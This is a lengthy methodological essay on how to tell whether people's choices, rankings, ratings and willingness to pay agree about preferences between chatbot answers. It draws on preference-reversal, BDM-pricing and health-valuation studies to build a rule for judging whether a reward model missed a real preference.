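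In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in an unfamiliar computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade point average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one.

| | 70 programs, average of 3.0 | 10 programs, average of 4.9 |
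|---|---|---|
| Candidates seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Candidates seen separately | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a good grade average looked like but didn't know whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot. Students who saw only one candidate therefore had to go by the grades, while those who saw both could tell that one had written seven times as many programs. The difference between the candidates was weak when students saw them together (p = .1), but the change between conditions was clear.

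Hsee later reported the same pattern in 1998. People judging separately can favor a small serving of ice cream that overfills its cup over a larger serving that leaves its cup partly empty. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of that article's studies. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a conference talk on the replication, reports that the preference for less under separate evaluation appeared in all three, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations. Evidence that people prefer more when they judge the options together was weaker.

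People usually choose between options jointly but price them separately, so some of the disagreement between choices and prices could come from this difference and not from the answer scale. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that when people evaluated gambles separately, they favored the riskier ones in both choice and pricing. Slovic and colleagues found evidence that separate evaluation is not the whole explanation. They asked 184 students to choose between delayed payments and to rate each payment by itself. The ratings contradicted the choices in only 11% of cases, compared with 52% when other students had given prices. However, all these students saw every option at some point, and Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge several options in turn may remember and compare them.

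Giving people a sense of the range reduces the problem. In another of Hsee's studies, students priced CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. The sound rating was a technical figure that few people could interpret. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). Among students who saw only one player, those shown the one that held more discs offered more ($256 against $212). When students knew the best and worst sound ratings on the market, they offered more for the better sound in both conditions. Researchers comparing methods can similarly start by showing everyone the same few answers, ranging from very poor to very good.

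This does not make either way of judging correct. Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the findings leave open whether either is reliable. An annotator who compares two answers can spot a difference that a user reading only one would never notice.

### What the methods should agree on

Suppose a person has a preference, so that each option x has a value v(x) to them that is higher for better options. They choose A over B when v(A) is greater than v(B), and rank A above B under the same condition. Choice and ranking should therefore give the same order for every pair, apart from random error. They differ only in that choices can form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), which a ranking cannot show.

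A rating should be a monotone function of value, so a better option never gets a lower score than a worse one. The two may get the same score, because a person who rates ten answers on a seven-point scale must give some of them equal scores. Researchers should count such ties as missing information rather than disagreement. The function also has to stay the same throughout the rating session, because someone who becomes stricter halfway through may rate a later answer below an earlier one that they like less.

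It is safer to compare only the order of ratings, not their spacing. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people judge gambles in two contexts, one with mostly low-value gambles and the other with mostly high-value ones. The context changed the spacing of the judgments but had little effect on their order.

For WTP, the prediction needs more assumptions. Let u(x, m) be how well off a person is with option x and m dollars. The most they would pay for B is the price p at which buying it leaves them exactly as well off as not buying:

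u(B, m − p) = u(nothing, m)

If the person prefers A to B when they have m − p dollars left, then buying A at price p would leave them better off than buying nothing. They would therefore pay more than p for A, and WTP gives the same order as choice. For this to work, four conditions must hold:

- The preference for A over B is the same after paying as before. This is plausible for a few dollars but less so for a large part of someone's income.
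- The budget does not limit the answer. If someone has only $5 to spend and values both options at more than that, both prices will be $5.
- The alternative to buying is the same for both options. Someone who can get an equivalent of A from a free chatbot will pay little for A, however good it is.
- The person does best by stating the true maximum.

Under these conditions all four methods should agree, but some agreements are more informative than others. Choice and ranking are nearly the same method. In both, the person compares options seen together without giving a number, and prominence probably affects both. Many people will rank five answers by comparing them two at a time, which amounts to a series of choices. Agreement between choice and ranking is therefore near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

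Rating and WTP use different units, and Mellers and colleagues found that attractiveness ratings and buying prices put the same gambles in different orders. When rating and WTP agree, the similarity of the tasks is therefore less likely to be the reason. But if people judge one option at a time, an attribute that is hard to assess alone may affect neither answer. Comparing WTP with choice addresses this problem, because people choosing between options see them together.

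How researchers count the methods also affects how strongly unanimity supports the existence of a preference. If choice and ranking count as a single method, the chance that coin tosses would produce unanimity rises from one in eight to one in four.

### Making an honest price the best answer

People can name any sum when nothing depends on the price they state. In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a procedure in which a person does best by stating the most they would really pay. After the person states a maximum, the experimenter draws a price at random from a range the person knows about. If the drawn price is at or below the stated maximum, the person buys the item at the drawn price. If it is higher, there is no sale.

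Suppose an answer is worth $3 to Ana, and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. If she states $4, the extra dollar matters only when the price falls between $3 and $4. At $3.50, she has to buy and loses 50 cents. If she states $2, she does worse only when the price falls between $2 and $3. At $2.50, she misses a purchase that would have left her 50 cents better off. Stating $3 avoids both mistakes. She has no reason to bargain, because her statement only determines whether she buys and doesn't affect the price.

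However, the penalty for small errors is tiny. With this range of prices, the average loss from stating b when the true value is v is (b − v)²/12 dollars, so an error of a whole dollar costs Ana about 8 cents. If she values two answers at $3.00 and $2.90 and swaps the two prices, she loses less than a fifth of a cent in total, even if both purchases are real. The procedure therefore rewards honesty but gives her hardly any incentive to put two similar options in the right order.

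Many people also misunderstand the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, tested a version for sellers with a card that anyone could exchange for $2, so the correct answer was $2. Only 16.7% of participants came within 5 cents of it. Cason and Plott conclude that some participants thought they would receive the price they had named, as in an ordinary sale. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated these results. Researchers who skip a practice round with an item of known value may therefore mistake confusion about the rules for a disagreement between methods.

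*On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing evidence that stated values also shift with the distribution of random prices, so researchers should use the same distribution for every option. A list of prices, with a yes or no for each, gives people the same incentive and is easier to understand. It also helps to look separately at people who bid zero for everything. Roosen, Marette and Blanchemanche (2010) compared BDM with a series of choices in *Value Elicitation using BDM and a Discrete Choice Mechanism*, and the differences in willingness to pay disappeared among engaged bidders who bid above zero.

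### The protocol step by step

The steps below put these requirements together. Each one prevents a particular error.

1. Have the same people answer by every method. If different groups use different methods, nobody can tell how far individuals agree with themselves. Suppose 60% of one group choose A and 60% of another group price A higher. If a single group had done both tasks, the share favoring A both times could be anything from 20% to 60%.

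2. Use a separate session for each method, ideally some days apart. In a single session people can remember what they chose and price the options to match, which produces false agreement.

3. Randomize the order of the sessions, the order of the options, and which answer appears on the left. If everyone chooses first and prices last, fatigue or growing familiarity will look like an effect of the method. The order of tasks may turn out not to matter. Slovic and colleagues found no significant effect of doing choice or pricing first, but they could only check because they had varied it.

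4. Ask each question twice. Without repeats, an unsteady answer looks like a disagreement between methods. If people order a pair the same way only 80% of the time when they repeat a method, nobody should expect two such methods to agree more often than that, even if both measure the same preference.

5. Let people say that they have no preference. It is best to offer "equally good" and "I can't say" as separate answers, because someone who is indifferent has a view and someone with a non-attitude does not. If 40% of people have no view and must answer anyway, any two methods will agree by luck for half of them. Researchers would see 80% agreement even though only 60% of people have a preference.

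6. Attach real consequences where possible. When answers cost nothing, people may offer money they would never spend or hurry through the choices. In the choice task, people can receive the option they chose. For rankings and ratings, the experimenter can draw two options at random and hand over the one with the higher position or score. Prices can use the procedure above. To keep earlier winnings from affecting later answers, the experimenter should draw one question at the end and make only that one count.

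The last step is awkward for chatbot answers because someone who has read an answer already has most of its value. Researchers could use prompts whose answers stay useful after reading, such as a request for a cover letter, and sell the right to keep the text. Slovic and colleagues note that people's choices and prices continue to conflict even when money is at stake, so real consequences will not remove every disagreement.

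### How many answers this takes

How much each person has to read depends on how the pairs overlap. Five answers to one prompt make ten pairs, so two such prompts give 20 pairs from ten texts. Using 20 prompts with two answers each also gives 20 pairs, but requires 40 texts. Ranking two answers is the same as choosing between them, so this second design also needs a third answer per prompt for the ranking task.

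| | 2 prompts, 5 answers each | 7 prompts, 3 answers each | 20 prompts, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Choices | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Rankings | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| Ratings | 10 | 21 | 40 |
| Prices | 10 | 21 | 40 |
| Total | 42 | 70 | 120 |
| Total with repeats | 84 | 140 | 240 |

The smallest design takes little time, but each text appears in four pairs, so one careless price can distort four comparisons. It also covers only two prompts. Seven prompts with three answers each is a reasonable compromise. Its 140 responses take a little over two hours at about a minute each. If the repeats have their own sessions, there are six sessions of about 21 minutes and two of about seven minutes for ranking. By comparison, each student in the 12-pair experiment by Slovic and colleagues gave about 48 responses without repeats: 12 choices, 24 prices and missing values for the 12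 pairs. A bet also takes far less time to read than a chatbot's answer. If 140 responses are too many, researchers should drop ranking first, because it adds the least to what choice already shows.

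## Telling noise, bias and vagueness from the absence of a preference

Someone who chooses one chatbot answer but offers more money for the other may have made a mistake in one of the tasks, been biased by one of the methods, had only a vague preference, or had no preference. Researchers should check for noise first, because it affects every method and lowers the agreement between them. They should conclude that a preference is absent only if noise, bias and vagueness don't explain the answers.

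### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even when both measure the same thing. The standard model treats each answer as a true score plus an error that is unrelated to anything else. These errors don't change the covariance between the two measures, but they increase the variance of each, and a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Because reliability is the share of variance that isn't random error, the correlation between the true scores is:

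r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

What psychologists call the correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose people's ratings of accuracy correlate .35 with the prices they offer for it, and the reliabilities are .60 for ratings and .50 for prices. The square root of .60 × .50 is about .55, so the corrected correlation is .35 / .55, or about .64. Without the correction, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the ratings and prices have little in common.

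Reliabilities this low are normal for willingness to pay (WTP). *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* (Jorgensen, 2023) reports that most sound studies that asked the same people twice found correlations of .50 to .70 between the two sets of answers. If two methods each have a reliability of .60, their results will correlate at only about .60 even if they measure the same preference.

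The correction also shows how much noise contributes when methods fail to converge. In the invented matrix that met all of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, correction raises the correlation between choice and WTP from .56 to .76. In the version with separate biases, the reliabilities were .75, and correction raises the correlation between methods only from .20 to .27. Noise therefore explains very little of that failure, and the methods must differ systematically.

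Dividing by a number below one also magnifies sampling error. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of .35 runs from about .17 to .51. In the first example, the corrected interval would run from about .30 to .93, even if the researchers knew the reliabilities exactly. An interval this wide is compatible with both weak and almost perfect convergence.

Estimating reliability by asking the same question again also assumes that the preference hasn't changed in between. Jorgensen points out that this is questionable if people form their preferences during the measurement. Someone who changes their mind between two sessions will look unreliable. Jorgensen's alternative is to ask each person in a single session whether they would pay each of several prices, in random order, and to estimate reliability from the consistency of the answers. This avoids assuming that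 preferences are stable between sessions, but people can remember their earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

There is a similar ceiling on how often two methods can put a pair of options in the same order. Let k₁ be the share of pairs that a person orders the same way when repeating one method, and k₂ the share for another method. If both methods reflect the same preferences plus independent errors, the highest agreement to expect between them is:

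½ + ½ × √((2k₁ − 1)(2k₂ − 1))

Someone who repeats 80% of their choices and 70% of the orderings implied by their prices should agree across the two methods on at most about 74% of pairs. If they agree on 72%, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. Agreement on only 55% would suggest something besides noise, provided there are enough pairs to rule out chance.

### Using one answer to remove the error in another

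Researchers may also want to estimate how much more people will pay for each extra rating point. Noise in the ratings makes this estimate too small. Suppose people will really pay 50 cents more per point, and the ratings have a variance of 5, of which 3 reflects real differences and 2 is error. An ordinary regression of price on rating will give a slope of $0.50 × 3/5, or 30 cents per point.

If people rated everything twice, the researchers can recover the right slope by dividing the covariance between the price and the second rating (0.50 × 3 = 1.5) by the covariance between the two ratings (3), which gives 50 cents. The errors drop out because the error in the second rating is unrelated to the price and to the error in the first rating. Econometricians call the second rating an instrumental variable. Swapping the two ratings gives another estimate, and combining both estimates uses all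 the data.

Economists used duplicate measures in this way in the Caltech Cohort Study, which repeatedly surveys Caltech students with money at stake. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for measurement error. One experiment was about why men choose to compete in tournaments more often than women. Earlier researchers had controlled for confidence and risk attitudes and interpreted the remaining gap as a difference in taste for competition. But controlling for a noisy measure of a trait removes only part of that trait's influence. After the economists accounted for the noise, confidence and risk attitudes explained the gap.

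The same mistake could easily happen with chatbot answers. Suppose people pay more for longer answers, even among answers they rated equally accurate. If longer answers tend to be more accurate and the ratings are noisy, length will partly stand in for accuracy that the ratings didn't capture, and the higher prices could be mistaken for a separate taste for length. Researchers could check this by asking for each rating twice before concluding that prices and ratings reflect different preferences.

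### Finding a bias: the first preference reversal experiments

A biased method pushes most people's answers in the same direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported the best-known case in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They suspected that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and to the size of the prize when they price them, so they built pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

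In each of three experiments, people, mostly students, first chose between the bets in every pair and then priced each bet separately. In the first, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about an hour after choosing. In the second, they stated the highest price they would pay. Both experiments used hypothetical bets. In the third, the experimenters explained the procedure to each person individually, played the bets with a roulette wheel and paid out the winnings.

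| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs analyzed | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price | Selling, hypothetical | Buying, hypothetical | Selling, real |
| Chose the safe bet, priced the risky bet higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the risky bet, priced the safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people priced the risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. They also said how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and their preferences were as strong when they reversed in this way as when they didn't. This is evidence that they were not indifferent between the bets when they chose the safe one.

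The third experiment did even more to prevent careless answers. People made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers and invited them to reconsider. Only the final answers counted. Six of the 14 participants still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time.

Selling prices probably exaggerated the effect in the first experiment. They averaged $3.56 above expected value for the risky bets and 7 cents below it for the safe bets. Buying prices for both kinds of bet averaged between a few cents and 44 cents below expected value, and reversals in the predicted direction became less common. Researchers who ask for buying prices (WTP) may therefore not see the rates found with selling prices.

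### Why noise cannot produce these reversals

Counting reversals in each direction is a useful start but not a complete test, because noise alone can produce an imbalance if most people prefer the same option and one method is noisier than the other. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and everyone makes errors in 5% of choices and 25% of price comparisons. About 20% of all participants will then choose A but price B higher, and about 8% will do the opposite, even though neither method is biased.

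Lichtenstein and Slovic allowed for this by testing a model in which each person has one true preference, and both methods report it with some error. Let p be the probability that a person prefers the safe bet. The model allows any error rate in choice and any other error rate in pricing, and it implies:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

Here a and d are the shares of answers where both methods favor the safe bet and where both favor the risky bet, and b and c are the shares of the two kinds of reversal. In the first experiment, a is .085, d is .459, b is .425 and c is .031, so the right side of the equation is about .29. But p(1 − p) is at most .25, when p is one half, so no true preference plus noise fits these numbers.

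The estimates were above .25 in all three experiments, but close enough that sampling error might have been responsible, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the case where p is exactly one half. Under the model, the two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, but they clearly were not in any of the experiments.

The model assumes that p and the error rates are the same for every pair, so rejecting it doesn't rule out every account based on noise. The second experiment also provides more specific evidence. People were more likely to choose the safe bet when the risky bet had the larger possible loss, but this difference didn't affect their prices. The ratio of the two prizes affected prices but had almost no relation to choices (r = −.03). If random error were the only problem, the same features of the bets should have influenced both tasks.

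### Whether real money removes the bias

Economists were not convinced that these results applied to people with something at stake. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran the experiment with 44 people whose choices were hypothetical and 46 who knew that one of their answers would count for real money. Everyone could also say they didn't care which bet they got, so indifferent people didn't have to pick one.

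Incentives hardly changed how often people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. This happened in 27% of all pairs in the hypothetical group and 25% in the paid group. People often cite the experiment as showing that incentives make preference reversal worse because, among cases where people chose the safe bet, prices favored the risky one 56% of the time in the hypothetical group and 70% in the paid group. That percentage is higher in the paid group because its members chose the safe bet less often, in 99 of 276 pairs, compared with 127 of 264 in the hypothetical group.

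Both ways of counting are legitimate. Dividing by all pairs shows how often choice and price conflict, while dividing by only the pairs where people chose the safe bet shows how often prices contradict that choice. The second rate can rise just because people choose the safe bet less often.

### Which answer is out of line

Preference reversal alone doesn't show whether people price the risky bet too high, price the safe bet too low, or choose inconsistently. To separate these possibilities, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, asked people to choose between the bets and price them, and also to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash.

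The added measure is informative when the cash amount falls between a person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the risky one, but prices the risky bet at $5 and the safe bet at $3. The researchers also offer them a choice between each bet and $4. If the prices are right, this person should take the risky bet over $4, and $4 over the safe bet. Their choices would then go in a circle, because they also choose the safe bet over the risky one. Any other pattern means that at least one price conflicts with a choice.

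| Risky bet or $4 | Safe bet or $4 | Interpretation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | $4 | Prices match the cash choices, but choices form a cycle | 10.0% |
| $4 | $4 | Risky bet priced too high | 65.5% |
| Bet | Bet | Safe bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| $4 | Bet | Both prices out of line | 18.4% |

Reversals occurred in 40% to 50% of cases, which is the usual rate. In 84% of these reversals, people overpriced the risky bet, sometimes while also underpricing the safe one. Only a small share involved cyclic preferences, which was evidence against theories that explain preference reversal that way. Tversky and colleagues attributed most of the effect to compatibility between prices and payoffs, and reported a similar reversal for payments at different dates.

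The experimenters also used a payment scheme that avoids the difficulties of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. If they drew a pair from the pricing task, the participant played the bet he or she had priced higher, and the exact prices had no other effect. Participants still showed preference reversals, so confusion about how to state an honest selling price cannot be the whole explanation.

However, the added measure was itself a choice, between a bet and cash. If choices share a bias, for example because people like certainty when they choose, this measure will share it too. "Priced too high" therefore only means too high compared with what people choose. A fairer test would need a measure that resembles neither choosing nor pricing, such as a rating, although ratings have their own distortions.

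Researchers can use the same design with chatbot answers. If someone chooses answer A over answer B but offers $2 for A and $4 for B, researchers can ask them to choose between A and $3, and between B and $3. Someone who takes $3 over B contradicts their $4 price for it. If most people do this, and the price of B stays high when they repeat the task, the price is probably biased relative to choice. If the contradictions change from one repeat to the next, noise is the better explanation.

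A person's reaction to being shown their reversal can add some evidence. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed in their third experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them by selling them the risky bet at the high price they had named, swapping it for the safe bet they said they preferred, buying that back at its lower price, and repeating the cycle. Two refused to change anything. A correction made under this much pressure may reflect a wish to look consistent more than a preference the person already had.

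### When a person has a range of values

Some disagreements come from vague preferences rather than from errors or a biased method. A person may be sure that an answer is worth more than $2 and less than $5 to them, without having a particular value in mind. If they must name one price, they will pick something from the range, and they may pick differently the next time. Economists call such preferences imprecise.

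Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, examined whether imprecise preferences can explain preference reversals. They measured how uncertain people were and tested a model in which each option has a range of acceptable values. As the model predicted, they found the usual reversal when people valued bets in money, and the opposite reversal when people valued them in probabilities, by stating the chance of a fixed prize that would be as good as the bet.

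Imprecision can produce reversals in one direction, as an invented example shows. Someone thinks A is worth $2 to $4 and B is worth $2 to $6. If they pick each price uniformly at random from its range, B gets the higher price three times out of four. If they choose A because its value is more certain, their prices will contradict their choice three times out of four. This one-way pattern arises because B has a wider range than A. It looks like a bias in pricing, but the person has no exact price for the method to distort.

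In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, economists measured such ranges directly. Participants compared a lottery with a list of cash amounts that rose in steps of 50 pence. For each amount, they could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. For a lottery with a 60% chance of paying £35 and a 40% chance of paying £17, someone might prefer the lottery up to £23, be unsure from £23.50 to £26.50, and prefer the money from £27. Participants then had to state the amount at which they would switch from the lottery to the money, and this answer could affect what they received.

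On average, 87% of the 79 participants reported a range for a given lottery. The ranges were wider for lotteries with more uncertain outcomes, covering roughly 15% of the gap between the best and worst prizes when one outcome was almost certain and about 25% when none was. They did not systematically widen or narrow when people repeated the task. Wider ranges went with larger changes in people's cash values from one repeat to the next, even after the economists accounted for features of the lotteries.

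Participants had no financial incentive to report these ranges accurately, and some may have claimed to be unsure because the form gave them that option. But the ranges varied sensibly with the lotteries and predicted how unstable people's other answers were, which would be surprising if the form alone had produced them. The width of the ranges, however, explained little about which people broke the standard rules of decision theory. Vagueness is probably common, but it may not explain every inconsistency.

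If vagueness explains a disagreement between methods, the prices a person gives for the same option should vary, but stay within limits the person can describe. The methods should conflict mostly on options whose ranges overlap, and options that are far apart should get the same order every time. When asked directly, the person should say they are unsure about the close pairs and sure about the others.

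A small improvement to one option can help distinguish vagueness from indifference. Someone who values A and B exactly equally should prefer A once it becomes slightly better, for instance after an editor removes a clumsy sentence. Someone with no settled order between A and B may prefer the edited A to the original A and still be unable to say whether either is better than B.

### What remains when there is no preference

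The absence of a preference is the hardest of these conclusions to support, because no answer indicates it directly. The strongest evidence is that a person's repeated answers match no more often than chance under every method, their disagreements have no consistent direction, and the answers don't become more consistent when the options are further apart. The person may also choose "I can't say" if it is offered. The people Converse described as answering as if by coin toss would produce this pattern.

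For a single pair of options, such evidence is always weak. Suppose a person slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time, whatever the method. Two of their answers will match 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Researchers would need about 200 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference. Nobody can judge the same two options 200 times without remembering them, so researchers should say that they found no evidence of a preference between them.

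Researchers can learn more by combining many pairs. In the design with seven prompts and three answers each, a person makes 21 choices and later repeats them. Someone who answered at random would match 15 or more earlier choices only about 4% of the time. If a person matches 11, and is about as consistent with ratings and prices, it is reasonable to infer that they have few firm preferences among these answers. But researchers can't tell from the total which pairs, if any, are exceptions.

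People without a preference can still answer consistently. Someone might construct the same answers each time, always choosing A but pricing B higher, which noise can't explain. Bias in one method is plausible if most people's choices and prices conflict in the same direction and a known distortion, such as prominence or scale compatibility, predicts it. Otherwise, the methods may be measuring different things, or the person may have no order of preference beyond what each task creates. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

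### A rule for declaring a convergent case

Claims that a reward model missed a preference need a rule for when a person's answers support a preference between two options. A case is convergent when all the elicitation methods rank the options in the same order and chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. One answer from each of four methods is not enough, since coin tosses would all agree in one case out of eight. If the person answers twice by each method, all eight answers would agree by chance in 2 × (1/2)⁸, or one case in 128, assuming that the errors are independent.

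A suitable rule is to count a pair as a convergent case only if choice, rating, ranking and WTP all favor the same option both times. An answer of "equally good" or "I can't say" rules the pair out, but a tied rating counts as missing. If both ratings are tied, six answers remain, and the probability that they all agree by chance rises to one in 32. The probability is the same if researchers treat choice and ranking as a single method and use only one of them.

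This rule also rejects many real preferences. A person who has a preference but a 10% chance of getting each answer wrong will get all eight right only 43% of the time. Allowing one exception recovers many of the rejected preferences but accepts more random answers, as the table shows.

| Rule | Coin tosses that pass | Real preferences that pass, 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
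| Four answers, all agree | 12.5% | 81% | 66% | 41% |
| Eight answers, all agree | 0.8% | 66% | 43% | 17% |
| Eight answers, at least seven agree | 7.0% | 94% | 81% | 50% |

How much this matters depends on how many pairs involve no preference. Suppose a person answers 500 of 1,000 pairs at random because they have no preference, and answers the other 500 according to a real preference but makes errors 10% of the time. Requiring eight matching answers would accept about 215 pairs with a real preference and 4 without one. Requiring seven out of eight would accept about 407 and 35, so 8% of the accepted pairs would involve no preference. Requiring four single answers to match would raise that to 16%.

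The strict rule is better for claiming that a reward model missed a preference, because each spurious case could lead to a false claim. The looser rule helps check how much the strict one excludes. Researchers should choose the main rule before looking at the reward model's scores, or they may be tempted to pick the rule that makes the model look better or worse. The strict rule mostly keeps easy comparisons, because people make fewer errors when one answer is much better than the other.

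The figure of one in 128 holds only if the answers are independent. If people remember their first answers, or construct the same answer whenever they see the same kind of question, the second round adds no information. Eight answers then count as four, and the probability of agreement by chance goes back to one in eight. An error that all the methods share would be more serious, since no number of repeats would reveal it.

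The table below shows how to interpret the most common patterns for one pair of options. Some patterns depend on other evidence, such as how other people answered or what happened when researchers changed an option.

| Pattern of answers | Most likely reading | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| All eight answers favor the same option | A preference, unless the methods share an error | Declare a convergent case |
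| One answer differs, and the same method favors the usual option on the other try | A preference with noise | Leave it out under the strict rule, or collect more repeats |
| Each method is steady, but one always favors the other option, and most people show the same conflict | Bias in at least one method | Add a different kind of measure to find out which |
| Each method is steady, but they conflict, and people differ in the direction | Methods measure different things, or each task creates its own preference | Define the trait more narrowly and ask again |
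| Prices vary within overlapping ranges, and a small improvement doesn't settle the order | A vague preference | Treat either order as acceptable |
| The person repeatedly says "equally good," and a small improvement settles the order | Indifference | Treat either order as acceptable |
| Repeats match about half the time in every method, even when the options are far apart | No evidence of a preference | Make no claim that a reward model missed one |

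## What the comparison of methods has found for health, public goods and risk

Health economists compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that relieve pain, so they need numbers for how good or bad a state of health is. *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel, 1997) had the same people use five of the several methods for getting these numbers, and tried to analyze the answers as a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. The study is the closest precedent for the test of preferences described so far, although it did not repeat the valuations and its choice task failed.

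### Five ways to value a state of health

The 104 participants were students in the Netherlands, most of them medical students. They valued 13 descriptions of health, each specifying no, some or severe problems in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

- For the rating scale, students placed all the descriptions on a drawing of a thermometer that ran from 0 (the worst imaginable health) to 100 (the best).
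- In the standard gamble, they compared living in the described state for good with a gamble that would give them the best imaginable health with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The value of the state is the p at which a student can't decide. Someone who can't decide at 90% gives the state a value of 90.
- In the time trade-off, they compared ten years in the described state with a shorter time in the best imaginable health, followed by the worst. Someone who finds nine years of the best health just as good gives the state a value of 90.
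- For willingness to pay (WTP), they imagined being in the described state with 700 guilders a month left after rent, food and other fixed costs. They said how much of this they would give up permanently to be healthy again. A payment of 70 guilders, a tenth of the money, also translates into a value of 90.
- In the paired comparisons, they saw two descriptions and chose the better one.

The standard gamble and time trade-off normally use death as the bad outcome. Krabbe and colleagues replaced it with the worst imaginable health, mainly to make the methods more comparable. The students did the rating and willingness-to-pay tasks in one session and the standard gamble and time trade-off ten days later. They did paired comparisons in both sessions.

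### When groups agree and individuals don't

Krabbe and colleagues averaged the students' values for each of 13 health states, separately for each of the four methods that produce numbers directly. All six correlations between the methods' averages were close to 1, but the levels differed considerably. The state with some self-care problems and no others averaged 68 on the rating scale, 90 by willingness to pay, 94 by time trade-off and 96 by standard gamble. Still, a simple curve converted average ratings into average time trade-off or standard gamble values, explaining 96% of the variance.

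The researchers also correlated the individual students' values for each health state separately. The table gives the typical correlation over the 13 states.

| Methods | Correlation across students |
|---|---|
| Standard gamble and time trade-off | .69 |
| Rating scale and WTP | .25 |
| Rating scale and time trade-off | .23 |
| Rating scale and standard gamble | .22 |
| WTP and time trade-off | .18 |
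| WTP and standard gamble | .15 |

The averages agree so well partly because averaging removes almost all the differences between students. The values students gave to a state typically had a standard deviation of 12 to 16 points, so an average over about 100 students has a standard error of less than 2 points. The averages for the best and worst states were 44 to 67 points apart. With errors this small and a range this wide, any two methods that order and space the states similarly on average will correlate almost perfectly. The correlations near 1 are good evidence that the group orders these states in much the same way by every method, but they would be just as high if individual students often contradicted themselves, as long as the contradictions canceled out.

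The low correlations in the table don't show that individual students lacked preferences, because correlations across people can also be low when everyone has similar preferences. In the standard gamble, for example, the values for the person with self-care problems had a standard deviation of only 5 points.

Some students would give up little of their budget except to escape the most severe states, while others would give up almost all of it to escape even moderately bad ones. Krabbe and colleagues suggest that some of the second group found the task too difficult, and that their answers stopped depending on the descriptions. Differences like these would lower the correlation between WTP and any other method, even if everyone agreed about which states were worse.

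The only high correlation, .69, is between the standard gamble and time trade-off, which are unusually similar methods. In both, students found the point at which they were indifferent between the described state and an alternative, and the alternatives had the same best and worst outcomes. They answered in similar ways, by dividing a pie chart into two probabilities or a bar into two lengths of time. They also did both tasks in the same session, which made it easier to carry an answer over from one to the other. The similar format is a more likely reason for the agreement than the shared session alone, because students also did the rating and WTP tasks in one session, and those correlated at only .25.

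We can't use the reliabilities that Krabbe and colleagues report to estimate how much noise lowered these correlations. They are .77 for the rating scale, .65 for time trade-off, .58 for the standard gamble and .49 for WTP. Each is the share of the variation in all the answers that comes from differences between the health states, so it is high when students agree with one another. But a correlation across students depends on differences between students, which lower these reliabilities. Using them to correct for attenuation would raise the correlation between the standard gamble and time trade-off to about 1.1, above the maximum possible value of 1.

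The results for the order of the states are more encouraging. Krabbe and colleagues measured how closely students agreed with each other on the ranking of the 13 states. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was .83 for the rating scale, .80 for WTP, .77 for time trade-off and .75 for the standard gamble. With this many students, these figures nearly equal the average rank correlation between pairs of students. Since the average orders are also nearly the same for all the methods, most students must have ranked the states fairly similarly from one method to another. Krabbe and colleagues don't report that similarity directly, and much of it would come from how they described the states.

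### The trouble with options that are obviously better

One health state dominates another if it is better in at least one area and no worse in any other. For example, some pain with no anxiety dominates some pain with some anxiety. In 43 of the 78 possible pairs, one state dominated the other. A person can order such a pair by reading the descriptions carefully, without needing a view about how pain compares with anxiety.

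Two methods can seem to agree about preferences when they agree only on dominated pairs, where the better option is obvious. Suppose both methods order all 43 dominated pairs correctly but agree no more often than chance on the other 35, where preferences matter. They would still agree on about 60 of the 78 pairs, or 78%. This gives a Kendall's tau of .55, which would look like moderate convergence.

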